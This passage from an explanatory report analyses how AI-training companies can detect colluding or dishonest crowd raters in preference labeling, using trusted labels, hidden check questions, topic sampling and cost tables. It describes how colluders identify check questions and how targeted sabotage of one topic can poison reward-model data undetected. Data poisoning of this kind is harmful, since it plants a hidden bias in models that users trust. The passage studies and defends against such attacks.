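The trusted labels also help to estimate α. Each rater has judged 2% of the collection, so about 21 of the 1,060 trusted pairs. A reliable rater matches the trusted label on about 16 of them, an impostor on 10 or 11, and someone who always lies on none. Individual scores are noisy, but across 500 people they show roughly how many are reliable. If the company uses these scores to build new candidates, it needs fresh trusted labels to test those candidates, because a candidate fitted to the old labels will look better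 on them than it is.

### Duplicate accounts

Colluders can lower α by opening more accounts. If they add 500 accounts to the original 500, α falls from 30% to 15%. With ten labels per pair, the reliable group's vote is then right on about 72% of pairs instead of 81%, and the company has to buy twice as many labels to get back to 81%.

Identity checks are the usual defense. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, companies such as Outlier, which pays people to train AI, link accounts to a local phone number, an address, and the holder's identity and tax number. But its reporters found a messaging group offering "verified" Outlier accounts from the United States, Canada and the Philippines. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell Mechanical Turk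 worker IDs.

Identity checks therefore make each fake rater more expensive but don't exclude them all, and they don't show whether a real person is honest. Stricter checks also raise privacy concerns. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in October 2026 about tracking and identity checks on Outlier. Outlier's owner, Scale AI, rejects the allegations, and regulators have not established any wrongdoing.

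Recruiting elsewhere may help more. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably not human, but about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and built the detector. If a better pool doubled α to 60%, the reliable group's vote would be right on about 90% of pairs.

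### Hidden check questions

Many companies rely on a simpler method, hiding questions with known answers among the ordinary ones and dismissing people who miss too many. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) gives the default settings of one platform, Figure Eight: a quiz of ten check questions, then one on each page of ten questions, with a pass mark of 70%.

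*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that the number of checks should be the square root of the number of labels a person gives, which is about 45 checks for 2,000 labels. With a pass mark of 70%, someone who always lies can't pass, and someone who guesses at random has less than a 1% chance of passing.

Reliable raters may also fail. Someone who is right 75% of the time fails about one time in five if the checks are as hard as ordinary pairs, but is very unlikely to fail if the checks are easy enough for them to get 90% right.

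Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, also recommend clear-cut checks, and add that the checks should look like ordinary items. They suggest using a few tens to a hundred checks, chosen from the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain. In their test with 90 people on Prolific, ordinary-looking preference pairs separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than checks containing an instruction such as "Please select the first option".

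Adding checks helps less than you would expect from statistics alone. If raters put in a fixed amount of effort, the uncertainty about who passes shrinks exponentially with the number of checks, *n*. But a long test reliably passes anyone who is clearly above the mark, so raters who want to save effort can do just enough work to land slightly above it. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), so quadrupling the number of checks cuts the variance by a little more than half.

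Checks can remove a large share of a crowd. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) asked 124 people on Prolific to mark errors in short descriptions of hotels. All had approval rates above 90% and could earn a bonus for passing two checks, yet only 24% passed. In-house experts examined 60 of the marked errors and found that 32 were not errors. Two language models, Gemma3 and o3-mini, passed the check that most people failed, so passing it doesn't show that a rater is human.

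*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes checks on a larger scale. During training, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests, and a group of 500 annotators could start the real work only after it passed at least 85% of its tests. The project also removed more than 350 people who failed several quality or performance checks.

Colluders can sometimes recognize check questions. If the company uses the same 45 for everyone, 500 people see each of them, while only ten see an ordinary pair. Checco and colleagues show that workers who pool what they have seen can use this difference to find the checks. In simulations based on real work records, colluders who took care only on the suspected checks stayed above the 70% pass mark. A larger set of checks makes this harder. The company can avoid the problem by creating trusted labels after the crowd has finished.

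### When the errors fall on one topic

Checks and a random trusted sample give little protection against colluders who behave well almost all the time. Suppose 100 of the pairs, or 0.1% of the total, are about a particular drug. The colluders always pick the worse answer on these 100, but on everything else they are right 75% of the time, like the reliable raters.

If the company draws a rater's 45 check questions at random, there is about a 4% chance that at least one is about the drug. Even if one is, a single wrong answer won't make a colluder fail. Clustering doesn't help either, because two raters share only 0.04 pairs about the drug on average.

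Outside this topic, all 500 people now act as reliable raters, and a vote of ten is right on 95% of pairs. On pairs about the drug, only 22.5% of votes are correct, and the vote is wrong on about 97 of the 100 pairs. The split in the votes doesn't reveal this, because about 77.5% of the votes on a sabotaged pair go to the wrong answer, which is close to the 75% or so that go to one answer on an ordinary pair.

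The theorems' guarantees don't rule out this kind of damage, because the error tolerance ε limits only the share of labels that are wrong, regardless of where they fall. A guarantee that 99% of the labels are correct allows 1,000 wrong pairs, enough to cover ten topics of this size. A model trained on the labels could learn the colluders' answers about the drug and still do well on any general test.

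A random sample of 1,000 trusted labels includes at least one pair about the drug with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Even if it does, one sabotaged pair would not stand out among the roughly 50 ordinary mistakes in the sample.

### Sampling by topic

The company can look for sabotage by sampling each topic separately. Suppose it divides the collection into 1,000 topics of 100 pairs, checks three random pairs in each, and flags any topic where at least two of the three labels are wrong. This takes 3,000 trusted labels. The check has a more than 99% chance of flagging the drug topic, and it also flags about seven topics that were not sabotaged. Relabeling all eight takes roughly 800 more trusted labels.

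The rule raises more false alarms when the labels are less accurate. If the labels are right on only 81% of pairs, it wrongly flags about 95 topics, and relabeling them takes another 9,500 trusted labels.

Colluders can also adapt. If they sabotage only half the pairs about the drug, the chance of catching them falls to about one half. If they target every answer that mentions a certain business, the 100 pairs may be spread over 100 topics, and the screen won't find them. The company collecting the labels can sort the pairs in several ways, such as by subject or by names mentioned, but each new sorting needs its own sample, and no set of sortings covers every possible target. Where mistakes would do serious harm, it is safer to label the whole topic.

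The table compares these options at two prices. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimated that each pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives the top rate that recruiters advertised for a civil rights attorney, which comes to $33 per pair at five minutes each.

| Purpose | Trusted labels | At $0.70 each | At $33 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of five candidates for the whole collection | 1,060 | $740 | $35,000 |
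| Screen 1,000 small topics for near-total sabotage | 3,000 | $2,100 | $100,000 |
| Choose a candidate separately in each of 20 large topics | 21,200 | $15,000 | $710,000 |
| Label every pair | 100,000 | $70,000 | $3.3 million |

The third option gives 95% confidence in each topic separately. It helps when different groups of raters are reliable on different subjects, but 100 bad pairs could still go undetected in a topic of 5,000.

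### When trusted labels alone are cheaper

Each crowd label costs little, but the plan needs many. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid people on Prolific $0.083 per label to judge TikTok comments for hate speech. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) paid £0.41 for three crowd labels of the same example, or about £0.14 each. Comparing two long answers would probably cost more. The next table uses the $0.083 price and assumes that the company identifies the reliable group perfectly.

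| Crowd labels per pair | Share of pairs labeled correctly | Cost of crowd labels | Trusted labels alone are cheaper if each costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | $83,000 | $0.84 |
| 30 | 94% | $249,000 | $2.52 |
| 67 | 99% | $556,000 | $5.62 |

If the plan needs ten crowd labels per pair, the crowd generally saves money only when a trusted label costs more than about ten times as much as a crowd label. At the prices in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained annotators would label all 100,000 pairs for $10,000 to $70,000, less than the cheapest crowd plan. But that team of fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, so the job would take 33 to 50 weeks.

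Low-quality crowds also cost more than their advertised price. Schmidtová and colleagues spent nearly £800, including pilot studies, on 992 judgments. That is about £0.80 per judgment, but about £3.40 per judgment from people who passed the checks.

Expert pay varies too much for a general answer. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed advertised rates from $24 to $300 an hour for AI training work in law, medicine and finance. At five minutes per pair, that is $2 to $25 per label. If expert labels cost $25 each, even the largest crowd plan in the table is much cheaper than having experts label everything, provided ordinary people can judge the pairs. If only lawyers can tell which answer is better, the reliable raters in the crowd have to be lawyers too, and crowd labels are no longer cheap.

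A crowd should save the most when a trusted label takes long, careful reading but a layperson can often guess right. But Schmidtová and colleagues concluded that crowdworkers were unsuitable for tasks with longer texts and potentially subjective judgments.

The company may not need 100,000 labels. Charikar and colleagues point out that a fixed budget can often buy either a small trusted dataset or a large, less trusted one. If the goal is to train a model and the mistakes are random, the correction for flipped labels described earlier makes 100,000 labels with 19% errors about as useful as 38,000 correct ones. By that measure, the break-even price for a trusted label rises from $0.84 to about $2.20. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small checked set barely improved the reward model.

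An AI model may be cheaper than either group of people. In Hartmann's test, the best model sorted 94.5% of the pronouns correctly, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of the participants with a background in English. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* estimates about $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, or $36,000 for 100,000 examples. Pronouns have clearer answers than preferences, so a model may not do as well here. The company can add the model's labels as a sixth candidate, which raises the number of trusted labels needed from 1,060 to about 1,100.
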